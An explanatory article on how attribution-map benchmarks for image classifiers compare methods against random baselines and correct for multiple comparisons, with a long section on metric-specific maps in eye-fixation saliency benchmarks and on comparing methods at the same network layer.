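# Comparing saliency methods against random baselines, with correction for multiple comparisons

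## What a saliency benchmark compares

An attribution method scores every part of an input for its importance to one output of a trained model. For an image classifier, it produces an attribution map, which has one score per pixel and is usually viewed as a heatmap. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods. A saliency benchmark runs several of them on the same images, scores their maps with one or more metrics, and ranks the methods. Each metric computes a single number from a map and the model or data used to evaluate that map.

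In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 13 attribution methods on eight trained networks. The table below shows scores for nine of the methods on one network, ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each score is an average over 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a dataset that includes a pixel-exact outline of the object in each picture.

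| Method | Pointing Game (higher is better) | Energy-based Pointing Game (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.027 | 2.69 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.64 | 0.31 | −0.019 | 3.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | – | 0.012 | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.004 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | −0.001 | 1.94 |
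| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.023 | 17.18 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.70 | – | 0.018 | 1.42 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | – | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.87 | – | −0.014 | 1.68 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 | not reported | not reported |

A random map gives each pixel an independent random number, without using the model. For each cell, we can therefore ask whether the method beats the random map by more than luck would explain. On the Pointing Game, Grad-CAM clearly does. Integrated Gradients scores 0.64 against the random map's 0.61, a difference that might be luck. Grad-CAM++ scores below the random map on the Pointing Game but far above it on the energy-based version. The benchmark has no random score for faithfulness correlation or Max-Sensitivity.

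### Two meanings of "saliency"

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes saliency methods as tools that highlight the relevant features of an input to a model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "saliency map" in the same sense in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, for the heatmap of attribution scores. Vision scientists instead use the term for a map that predicts where people will look in an image. A program that makes such predictions is called a fixation model, and its developers can check it against eye-tracking recordings.

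A saliency map that explains a classifier can look like a fixation map, but a fixation map shows where people look and needs no classifier. Gaze researchers found early on that which map scores best depends on the metric. Below, "saliency" means the explanation of a classifier unless the sentence is about eye movements.

### The methods that recur

The gradient method computes how fast the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly, and takes the size of that derivative as the pixel's importance. Input×Gradient multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value, which in a linear model gives exactly the pixel's contribution to the output. Both can miss important pixels when the class score saturates, because a small change to such a pixel may then hardly move the score. To address this, Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along the straight line from an "empty" reference image,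 such as uniform grey, to the real image. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids that record where in the image the network detected some pattern. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids up and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. On several of the networks in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, the grid is only 7 by 7 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the resulting saliency maps are blobs. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighting built from higher derivatives.

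Other methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion slides a grey patch over the image and records how far the class score drops at each position. LIME removes random sets of superpixels (clumps of similar neighbouring pixels), fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and uses its coefficients as the scores. SHAP methods estimate Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) describes SHAP as giving each feature its average contribution over the orders in which features can be revealed one by one. An image has too many orders to try them all, so SHAP variants approximate this average. KernelSHAP uses a specially weighted version of LIME's fit, DeepSHAP passes scores backwards through the network for several reference inputs, and GradientSHAP averages gradients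 at random points between reference inputs and the image.

### The metrics that recur

Deletion removes pixels in the order of importance that the map gives, most important first, and averages the model's output over the steps. In the notation of Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, slightly simplified:

deletion score = (1/L) × [m(x₁) + m(x₂) + … + m(x_L)]

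Here x_k is the image without its k highest-ranked pixels, m is the model's output for the class in question, and L is the number of steps. If the output depends on the highest-ranked pixels, it drops sharply early on and the average is low, so a lower deletion score is better.

Suppose a model takes an image of four pixels, A, B, C and D. Its output is 0.1, plus 0.5 if A is present, 0.2 if B is present and 0.1 if C is present. Pixel D has no effect on the output. The output for the whole image is 0.9.

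| Order of removal | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| B, A, D, C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

A map with the right order scores 0.20, and one that swaps A with B and C with D scores 0.30. To judge whether 0.30 is good, a reader needs the chance score, the average score of a random order, which is 0.40 here.

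Insertion starts from an image with everything removed, restores pixels from the most important down, and averages the output, so a high score is good. In the four-pixel model, the insertion score is always 1 minus the deletion score, so a map that beats chance on one metric beats it on the other. Real networks are not additive, so the two metrics can disagree. They agree for a sign-language classifier in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), where Grad-CAM beats a random order on both insertion (0.888 against 0.605) and deletion (0.081 against 0.211).

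Both metrics "remove" a pixel by replacing it with something else. Doing this in random order leaves speckle all over the image, which can ruin a prediction by itself, whereas Grad-CAM's order removes one compact region and leaves the rest intact. Gevaert and colleagues tried filling in pixels with the dataset's average colour, random noise and a local blur, each of which leaves information behind or makes the image unnatural in a different way. They also stopped deletion at 15% of the pixels to limit the damage. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods on deletion and insertion is highly sensitive to the choice of fill-in.

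The Pointing Game uses only the peak of the map. An image counts as a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, and the score is the share of images that are hits. Nishankar and colleagues counted a peak anywhere inside the rectangle around the object as a hit. Those rectangles cover 59% of the image on average, which is why a random map does so well. The energy-based Pointing Game measures the fraction of attribution across the whole map that falls within the object's exact outline. The area inside the outline is 18% of the image on average, so the chance score is 0.18. The difference between the two measures also explains the Grad-CAM++ results in the opening table, because its peak often misses the rectangle while much of its remaining attribution lies on the object.

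Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and computes the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1, between each set's total attribution and the drop in output when it is removed. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 sets of 224 pixels per image, each less than half a percent of the image. With 20 pairs of unrelated values, correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23. The scores of individual images in their benchmark had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25, so a single image's score carries almost no information in this set-up. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) removes square patches instead, on the grounds that removing scattered single pixels is poorly suited to images.

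Max-Sensitivity perturbs the image slightly, recomputes the map, and records the largest change found. It measures only stability, so a blank map, which never changes, would get a perfect score of zero. Attention rollout, which traces a transformer's attention from layer to layer, comes close. Nishankar and colleagues report a score of 0.09 for it on ViT-B/16, with maps that are nearly flat.

### Why a score means little alone

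For most models, nobody knows how much the output depended on each pixel. Wang and colleagues point out that there is only one prediction but an unknown importance score for every feature, over 50,000 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so infinitely many ways of dividing the credit are consistent with the same output. Saliency methods narrow the choice by making different assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

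An outline of the object does not show which parts of the image a classifier relied on. Wang and colleagues describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A correct saliency map for that classifier would highlight the snow and so score badly on both Pointing Games. Researchers sometimes build partial ground truth into the data, for instance by pasting objects into scenes and training a network to recognise either the object or the scene, but that ground truth applies only to that dataset and network.

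A benchmark can still compare a saliency method with a random map, which has no access to the model. A method that cannot do better than the random map on a metric has given no evidence, on that metric, of having found anything. A method can also do worse than random, although *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) notes that earlier work used the random explainer as a worst-case reference point. Grad-CAM++ did worse than random on the Pointing Game in the opening table, and Grad-CAM did too, scoring 0.55, on another of Nishankar and colleagues' networks.

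### Telling a difference from luck

A statistical test starts by assuming a null hypothesis, here that the method's map is no better than a random one. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Of the 24 possible orders of four pixels, 8 have a deletion score of 0.30 or lower, so the map that scored 0.30 has a p-value of 8/24, or about 0.33. Only one order reaches 0.20, so that score has a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.04 means that a useless method would do this well about 4% of the time, not that the method has a 4% chance of being useless.

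The same reasoning applies to Integrated Gradients' score of 0.64 on the Pointing Game. If chance is 0.61, the hit rate over 1,000 images has a standard error of about √(0.61 × 0.39 / 1000), or 0.015. That puts 0.64 about two standard errors above chance, with a p-value of roughly 0.03. But 0.61 is itself a measurement, and the average area of the rectangles implies a chance rate of 0.59. Against 0.59, the same score is more than three standard errors above chance, and p drops below 0.001. Nishankar and colleagues tested for significant differences between methods across networks, but did not test any single score against the random map.

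For most metrics, a paired comparison detects differences much better than a comparison of two averages, because the model's output stays high on some images whatever is removed and drops at once on others. Suppose a method's deletion scores on three images are 0.20, 0.55 and 0.80, and the random map's scores on the same images are 0.25, 0.61 and 0.86. The averages, 0.52 and 0.57, are close compared with the spread across images. But the method's score is lower, and therefore better, on every image, by 0.05 or 0.06. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) pairs each image's insertion and deletion scores with random scores for the same image. Gevaert and colleagues likewise drew one random map per image and compared every method with it.

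The effect size measures how large a difference is, which a p-value alone does not show. With enough images, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, beats LIME with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ but an effect size of only 0.039. Murphy and Shrestha's results on ResNet-50 show that a difference from chance can also be clear but small. They report the insertion score minus the deletion score, with the same blurred image as the fill-in for both. A random order should score about zero, because restoring a random half of the pixels leaves the same kind of image as removing a random half. The plain gradient scored 0.021 ± 0.006, clearly above zero but far below SmoothGrad's 0.165.

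A benchmark runs many tests, which makes false successes more likely. Suppose someone tests 100 useless attribution methods against a random map at the 0.05 level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false success, so the expected number is 100 × 0.05 = 5. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Nishankar and colleagues' full grid has 450 cells, from 90 pairings of method and network and five main metrics. If every method were useless, testing all 450 cells at the same level would produce an average of 22.5 false successes unless the analyst corrected for the number of tests.

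## Models, maps and metrics in eye-fixation benchmarks

To test a fixation model, vision scientists let observers look freely at photographs while an eye tracker records the fixations, the points where the gaze rests. In this section, a "map" is a model's prediction of where those fixations fall.

For years, the MIT Saliency Benchmark was the standard comparison. Its organisers withheld the fixations of 39 observers on 300 photographs (the MIT300 dataset). Other researchers submitted one map per photograph, and the organisers scored that same map on eight metrics. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2018) reports that the ranking of the models changed dramatically with the choice of metric.

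Kümmerer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty in naming a best model to the maps used for scoring. A map that scores well on one metric has the wrong shape for another, however good the model, so a team that can submit only one map will score lower than it could on some metrics. Most of the field had previously concluded that the metrics measure different things and that the best model therefore depends on the metric chosen.

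### Three definitions

Their remedy comes from Bayesian decision theory, which separates a belief from the action someone takes on it. A 30% chance of rain is a belief. Whether to carry an umbrella depends on that belief and also on how much one minds getting wet. For gaze prediction, the definitions are:

- A **model** is a probability density p(x, y | I), which gives the probability of a fixation at each point (x, y) of an image I.
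- A **metric** is a utility, a rule that scores a map against recorded fixations.
- A **map** is a prediction derived from the model's density for one particular metric. It is the map with the highest expected score if fixations really do follow that density.

As a formula, the map for metric M is

s_M = the map s that maximises E[M(s; D)], where D is a set of n fixations drawn independently from p.

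The calculation is a fixed transformation of the density, so one trained model yields a map for every metric without retraining. The recorded fixations serve only to score the finished map. Explanations of classifiers have no comparable record to score against, which limits how much of the scheme applies to them.

### The best map for each metric

| Metric | What it computes | Best map under density p | Status |
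|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Probability that a fixated pixel has a higher map value than a pixel picked at random | p, or any map with the same order | Exact |
| Shuffled AUC | The same, but the comparison pixel comes from fixations on other images | p divided by the centre bias | Exact |
| NSS (normalised scanpath saliency) | Average map value at the fixations, after rescaling the map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | p | Exact |
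| Information gain | Average log probability at the fixations, minus that of a comparison density | p | Exact |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | How far the map is from the blurred fixations, with both as probability distributions | p, blurred | Exact |
| CC (correlation coefficient) | Pearson correlation between the map and the blurred fixations | p, blurred | Approximate |
| SIM (similarity) | Overlap of the map with the blurred fixations | No general formula | Numerical search |

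The centre bias is the tendency to look near the middle of a picture whatever it shows.

For NSS, let the image have N pixels, and let p_i be the probability that a fixation lands on pixel i. The expected score of a rescaled map q is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_N q_N, or ⟨p, q⟩ for short.

Because NSS rescales every map anyway, adding a constant to a map or multiplying it by a positive number leaves its score unchanged. So we can shift and stretch each candidate map until it has the same mean and the same sum of squares as p, without affecting which candidate is best. For any two lists of numbers,

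⟨p, q⟩ = ½ (‖p‖² + ‖q‖² − ‖p − q‖²),

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of p. After the stretching, ‖p‖² and ‖q‖² are the same for all candidates. The expected score is therefore highest when ‖p − q‖², the squared distance between map and density, is smallest. That distance is zero when q = p, so the best map for NSS is the density itself.

Information gain requires a map that is a probability distribution, with no negative values and a total of 1. If b is the comparison density, usually the centre bias, the expected score of a map q is

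Σ p_i (log q_i − log b_i).

The part with b does not depend on q, so it has no influence on which q is best. Subtracting Σ p_i log p_i, which does not depend on q either, leaves

Σ p_i (log q_i − log p_i) = −KL(p, q).

The KL divergence KL(p, q) measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The best map is again the density. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits per fixation.

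AUC, the area under the curve of hits against false alarms, equals the success rate in a guessing game. The guesser sees two pixels, one that an observer fixated and one drawn from some other distribution u, and picks the one with the higher map value. If p is the distribution of fixations, the pair has probability p(1)u(2) when pixel 1 is the fixated one and p(2)u(1) when pixel 2 is, so the better guess is the pixel with the larger ratio p/u. In plain AUC, u is uniform, so the best map ranks pixels by p. In shuffled AUC, u is the centre bias, so the best map ranks pixels by p divided by the centre bias.

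Suppose a model gives four pixels, A to D, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the centre bias gives them 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The best order for AUC is A, B, C, D, which ranks the pixels by the model's probabilities. The best order for shuffled AUC is C, B, D, A, which ranks them by the ratio of the model's probability to the centre bias (about 0.83, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.0 for A to D). Pixel A drops from first to last because observers look there more often on other images than the model predicts for this one.

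| Map | AUC | Shuffled AUC | NSS | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density: 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.035 |
| Same order, even steps: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.014 |
| Density divided by centre bias: 0.83, 1.2, 1.5, 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.56 | −0.33 | −0.46 |

The chance score is 0.5 on AUC and shuffled AUC, and 0 on NSS. So a perfect model scores below chance on shuffled AUC if its developers submit the density, and below chance on AUC and NSS if they submit the ratio. AUC depends only on how the pixels rank, so the map with even steps has the same AUC as the density, but it has lower information gain than the centre bias.

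The even steps help when a map is saved as an image file, which usually stores only 256 levels of brightness. A good model assigns tiny probabilities to most of an image, and these all end up in the lowest level. Kümmerer and colleagues found that saving the density of DeepGaze II, their fixation model, in this way lowered its AUC by 0.004. Spreading the values evenly over the available levels first cut the loss to 0.00004. On some leaderboards, the two best models differ by less than 0.004.

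KL divergence, CC and SIM compare the map with a blurred version of the recorded fixations. The usual blur is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, which is 35 pixels in the MIT data. For KL divergence, the argument used for information gain applies again, but the best map is now the average of the blurred records that the density would produce. Since blurring is linear, that average is the density after the same blur. If the four pixels lie in a row, and the blur leaves 70% of each fixation in place and moves 30% to the adjoining pixels, the best map is about (0.395, 0.383, 0.165, 0.058), which gives pixels A and B nearly equal values.

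CC rescales each blurred record to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before comparing it with the map. The optimal map is the average of these rescaled records. Tightly clustered fixations give a record with a larger standard deviation than scattered ones, so rescaling changes how much each possible record counts in the average. There is no simple formula for this average, so Kümmerer and colleagues use the blurred density instead. To check this approximation, they drew 100,000 sets of 1, 10 or 100 fixations from a test density and estimated the optimal map from them. On fresh samples, the estimated map scored slightly higher than the blurred density every time.

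SIM takes the smaller of the map's value and the record's value at each pixel, then adds these up. The map with the highest expected score depends on the number of fixations. With a single fixation and no blur, the record is 1 at the fixated pixel and 0 elsewhere, so SIM is the map's value at that pixel. In the four-pixel example, a map that puts everything on pixel A has an expected score of 0.5, while the true density scores only 0.365. With many fixations, the record approaches the density, and the density becomes the best map. For intermediate numbers of fixations, Kümmerer and colleagues start from the blurred density and improve it step by step on simulated sets of fixations. The gain over the blurred density averaged only 0.006 in their experiments, but the top five models on the MIT benchmark were within 0.02 of each other on SIM.

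### Do the rankings agree afterwards?

Kümmerer and colleagues first tested the maps on an invented density, so that the model was correct by construction. They drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from it and scored five maps, all derived from that density, on the seven metrics. Each map scored best on the metrics it was designed for and on no others. The AUC map, for instance, had an NSS of 1.37 and a CC of 0.68, compared with 2.02 and 0.94 for the blurred map. The SIM map was only slightly better than the blurred map on SIM (0.828 against 0.824) and clearly worse on KL divergence (0.25 against 0.14). Even with a perfect model, the choice of map can change a score by more than the gap between rival models.

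The test on real data used six models and MIT1003, a public dataset with the fixations of 15 people on 1,003 images. The models ranged from AIM, which predates deep learning, to the deep networks SalGAN and DeepGaze II. Only DeepGaze II already predicted a density. For the other five, Kümmerer and colleagues fitted a centre bias and a curve that turns map values into probabilities, choosing both to maximise information gain on MIT1003.

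With the original maps, model rankings were very inconsistent across metrics. Converting the models to densities removed much of the disagreement, but some remained when every metric used the same map. The table shows the remaining disagreement about the two best models when every metric used the density as its map, and the result when each metric had its own map.

| Metric | Density as the map: SalGAN | Density as the map: DeepGaze II | Own map: SalGAN | Own map: DeepGaze II |
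|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled AUC | 0.705 | 0.737 | 0.756 | 0.778 |
| NSS | 2.22 | 2.49 | 2.22 | 2.49 |
| CC | 0.749 | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.807 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.483 | 0.489 | 0.463 | 0.386 |
| SIM | 0.644 | 0.634 | 0.655 | 0.685 |

With the density as the map, SalGAN scores best on CC, KL divergence and SIM, and DeepGaze II scores best on the other metrics. DeepGaze II scores best on all of them when each metric uses the right map. Kümmerer and colleagues conclude that the six models then rank in the same order on every metric. In their published scores, however, BMS and eDN swap places on SIM, at 0.5721 and 0.5717.

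The agreement is still impressive, but five of the six models in this comparison differed slightly from their published versions. The conversion gave each of them a centre bias fitted to the same fixations used to score it. Overfitting is probably minor, because there were so few fitted values and over a thousand images. The added centre bias matters more, because it can improve a model that had none, and the comparison no longer shows how well the original predicted the overall spread of gaze.

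### When the density is wrong

A map derived from a model's density for a given metric is the best map for that metric only if fixations follow that density. Kümmerer and colleagues concede that a model with a bad density can score better with a map meant for another metric. AIM did so on NSS, scoring 1.52 with the blurred map and 1.50 with its own density. The blurred map also had a slightly higher information gain, 0.277 against 0.274, which means that AIM's density was too sharp and blurring improved its predictions.

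They also concede that a model trained directly on a metric might score higher on it than a map derived from a density. They expect any such gain to be small, because some of the original maps came from models trained on particular metrics, and none of these did better than the derived maps.

Two imperfect models will not necessarily rank the same way on every metric, because one may put the pixels in a better order while the other has more accurate probabilities. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) lists scores for several models on the CAT2000 dataset, and two of them rank differently depending on the metric. UNISAL, a deep network, is ahead of ICF, an older model based on local contrast, on information gain, AUC and shuffled AUC. ICF is ahead on NSS, CC, KL divergence and SIM, with a CC of 0.779 against 0.740. Both have an information gain score, so the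 benchmark presumably treated both as densities and gave each metric its proper map. Giving each metric its proper map removes disagreement caused by the wrong type of map, but not disagreement caused by models being wrong in different ways.

### Choosing a metric by purpose

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, had responded to the same conflict with advice on which metric to use. They studied eight metrics: the seven above and the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one map into the other. They attribute the differences in ranking to how the metrics penalise missed fixations and false alarms, whether they allow for the centre bias, and whether they give credit for near misses. They recommend KL divergence and information gain for models that predict probabilities.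 For a benchmark like MIT's, where entrants could submit any kind of map but were expected to model viewing habits such as the centre bias, they recommend NSS or CC.

Bylinskii and colleagues recommend NSS and CC for such a benchmark, but this advice does not settle the ranking when every metric scores the same map. With the density as the map, NSS ranks DeepGaze II above SalGAN, and CC ranks them the other way round. Bylinskii and colleagues examined metrics separately from any processing of the maps, and that processing resolves this conflict.

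Even when each metric is computed on the right map, whether a model should get credit for the centre bias depends on the model's intended use. Kümmerer and colleagues suggest shuffled AUC for settings where the centre bias differs from that in the training data. They regard the benchmark's many metrics as an advantage when models are scored with metric-specific maps, since each metric corresponds to a different task.

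The scheme also affects how readers should compare maps. Papers on gaze prediction often print the maps of several models side by side. On one of the MIT1003 images, different models' maps for the same metric looked more alike than one model's maps for different metrics. If one map is smooth and another is spiky, the difference may come only from one developer targeting CC and the other NSS.

### The MIT/Tübingen benchmark

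Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues launched the *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*, the successor to the MIT benchmark, in November 2019 and built the scheme into it. A team can submit either a density or a plain map. The organisers derive the best map for each metric from a density and score that, but they score plain maps as they are. The submission rules ask for the logarithm of the density in a data file, because image files cannot hold the actual values. The benchmark dropped the Earth Mover's Distance because nobody has an analytic solution for its best map.

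The organisers also changed several details of the old MIT scoring code, which counted several fixations on the same pixel as one. This distorts scores when there are many observers. The old code also added random noise to maps to break ties in AUC. The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's code handles ties directly, so a constant map gets an AUC of exactly 0.5.

Part of the leaderboard still has the old problem because plain maps are still accepted. In January 2026, the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's table for MIT300 had DeepGaze IIE, a 2021 model that predicts densities, in first place with an AUC of 0.883. Clueify, a plain-map entry, was second among the models at 0.881. But Clueify's NSS was only 1.49, compared with 2.53 for DeepGaze IIE and 1.70 for OpenSALICON, whose AUC is just 0.814. A map whose values are well ordered but badly spaced would produce this pattern, much as the AUC map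 did in the simulation. Unless Clueify's developers provide a density, nobody can tell how good the model is on NSS.

The strongest published results come from a newer paper, *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, which introduced the model now known as DeepGaze MSDB. The model beat all earlier models on all seven metrics and on all three of the benchmark's datasets (MIT300, CAT2000 and COCO-Freeview). On MIT300, it raised AUC from 0.883 to 0.894 and information gain from 1.07 to 1.25 bits per fixation.

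The model has fewer than 20 dataset-specific parameters, such as the centre bias, the amount of blur and the weight of large and small image features. A version trained on other datasets had an information gain of 0.20 on CAT2000. Refitting only these parameters to CAT2000's training images raised the information gain to 0.43 and AUC from 0.871 to 0.881. More than half of the final information gain therefore came from fitting general viewing habits in CAT2000, without changing the part of the network that predicts which objects attract the eye.

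DeepGaze MSDB also scored above the human ceiling on two of the three datasets, which should be impossible. The ceiling measures how well the other observers' fixations predict those of an observer left out. The benchmark estimated this by placing a Gaussian of the same width on each of the other observers' fixations and adding a little centre bias and a uniform background. In *Raising the Ceiling*, Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026) replaced this with a more flexible estimate. They used narrow Gaussians where fixations cluster and wide ones where fixations are sparse, included DeepGaze MSDB's own prediction in the mixture, and tuned the mixture separately for each image.

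| Test set | DeepGaze MSDB | Old ceiling | New ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT300 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.45 |
| CAT2000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| COCO-Freeview | 1.07 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

All values are information gain in bits per fixation. The new ceiling is above the model on all three datasets, partly because the ceiling comes from a mixture that includes the model. The mixture can give the model all the weight, so it should hardly ever score worse. Agrawal and colleagues respond to the charge of circularity by pointing out that the model supplies information from other images and is never given the held-out fixation. That is a fair defence of the estimate as a description of gaze, but the ceiling still depends on the model under test. Tuning the mixture on the same held-out fixations used to measure it also probably makes the ceiling slightly too high. It is more telling that the adaptive Gaussians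 gave substantial gains without DeepGaze MSDB, even on a dataset with 200 observers per image.

For AUC, NSS and information gain, a better estimate of human gaze changes only the ceiling, because these metrics score models on the raw fixations. For CC and KL divergence, the estimate is the target, so changing it changes the models' scores and can change their ranking, as Agrawal and colleagues point out. For example, in July 2023 the benchmark's organisers discovered that they had blurred the CAT2000 fixations by the wrong amount. When they corrected the blur and re-evaluated all the models, the scores on CC, KL divergence and SIM changed slightly. Changing the estimate also changes which map is best. If a more elaborate estimate replaced the fixed blur, blurring the density would no longer give the best map, and developers would have to approximate it by simulation.

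## Keeping the classifier, the attribution map and the metric apart

As in gaze prediction, a map that explains a classifier can suit one metric and not another. Suppose an attribution map gives four pixels the scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the object covers the first two. Its score on the energy-based Pointing Game is 0.7. Squaring the four scores raises this to 0.83 but adds no information about the classifier. The deletion score and the plain Pointing Game score do not change, because the order of the pixels stays the same.

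Kümmerer and colleagues could derive the best gaze map for each metric from a fixation model's density. An attribution method provides only scores, and the classifier's probabilities are of classes, not of whether a pixel mattered. For the deletion metric, one could search for the removal order that makes the output drop fastest, but the resulting map would be fitted to that metric and to one way of filling in removed pixels. Researchers therefore have to separate the classifier, the map and the metric by experimental design, either keeping a setting the same for all methods or deliberately varying it in the same way for all of them.

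### What to fix or vary

| Setting | How it can pass for a difference between methods | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone (the trained network) and checkpoint (a saved state of its training) | One method runs on a network that happens to suit it | Run every method on the same saved networks, and on several of them |
| Explained output | One map explains a class's raw score and another its probability | Explain the same output throughout |
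| Layer | A map from a late layer covers only the end of the network | Compare methods at the same layer |
| Method settings | A poor patch size, rule or reference input makes a good method look weak | Report results for a range of settings |
| Sign | Absolute values turn evidence against a class into evidence for it | Treat all maps alike, or report both versions |
| Smoothing and upsampling | One map scores better only because it is blurrier | Give every map the same blur and resolution |
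| Normalisation | A shift in the scores gives credit to pixels that had none | Rescale without moving zero |
| Metric settings | One removal order or fill-in favours one kind of map | Use the same settings for all, then repeat with others |

Many benchmarks run each method at its usual layer with its usual settings. This is useful to someone who will use the defaults, but it cannot show whether a difference in scores comes from the method, the layer or the settings.

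The choice of explained output is easy to overlook. The logit is the network's raw score for a class, before the softmax function turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. Suppose a two-class network computes a cat logit of 2 × ears + 3 × fur and a dog logit of 3 × fur. The gradient of the cat logit is 2 for ears and 3 for fur, so fur looks more important. The probability of "cat" depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 2 × ears, so its gradient for fur is zero. In general, the gradient of the probability p_c of class c is

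∂p_c/∂x = p_c × (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂x),

where z_k is the logit of class k. The bracket removes whatever raises all the logits equally. If someone explains the logit with one method and the probability with another, two correct maps can disagree.

Normalisation can cause a similar problem. A common form rescales each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 1. Scores of −1, 0 and 1 then become 0, 0.5 and 1, and a pixel with no influence receives a third of the map's total score. Grad-CAM usually discards negative scores, so its lowest score is often already 0 and the rescaling does not shift its map. This would give Grad-CAM an advantage over any method with signed scores on the energy-based Pointing Game.

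### Methods that explain only the last layers

Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, so its map leaves out what the network did before that layer. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients assign scores to the pixels themselves and have to account for the whole network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, argue that Grad-CAM therefore solves a much easier problem. They write the network f as two parts:

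f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x)).

The attribution method explains only f_explain and treats the output of f_pre as its input. In normal use, f_pre contains all the convolutional layers for Grad-CAM and no layers for most gradient methods. To remove this difference, Rao and colleagues split the network at the same layer for every method. They did this at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of seven convolutional networks.

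They scored the maps with the Grid Pointing Game. Four images of different classes form a 2 by 2 grid, and the method explains the network's output for one of those classes. The score is

L = positive attribution inside the right cell / positive attribution in the whole grid.

An attribution map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues used only images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 maps per method.

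Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over the gradient methods came largely from the layer at which the methods were applied. At the input, the gradient methods put positive scores outside the right cell nearly as often as inside it, but at the last layer, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did badly everywhere except near the last layer, and its median score at the input of VGG19 was below 0.25.

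For Input×Gradient, part of this agreement follows from algebra. In five of the seven networks, the step after the last convolutional layer is a plain average over all positions, so every position has the same gradient. Grad-CAM's average gradient then equals the gradient at each position, and both methods compute the same weighted sum of feature maps. Grad-CAM also discards negative values, but the Grid Pointing Game ignores those. The two VGG networks lack the averaging step, so the agreement there is an experimental finding.

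Comparing saliency methods at the same layer does not show which layer is best for a user. A map from the last layer is coarse and covers little of the network, while a map from the input is detailed but noisy.

#### Inputs that cannot have mattered

The Grid Pointing Game can penalize a correct attribution map. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may use features of one dog as evidence for the other's breed. A map that correctly highlights both dogs would then lose points.

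Rao and colleagues therefore built DiFull, a setting in which the other cells cannot affect the output. Each of the four images passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the final part of the network that computes the class scores. Any attribution outside the right cell must therefore be wrong. They also put images of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells, to catch methods that highlight everything typical of a class whether or not the network used it.

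Grad-CAM highlighted both copies because it averages the gradient over the whole grid and applies that average everywhere, including the disconnected cells, where the gradient is zero. RISE also gave credit to disconnected cells, because it averages the output over many random masks, and pixels that share a mask share the credit. Occlusion and the gradient methods were nearly perfect. Results were similar in DiPart, a milder version in which each head can still pick up features from neighbouring cells near the border.

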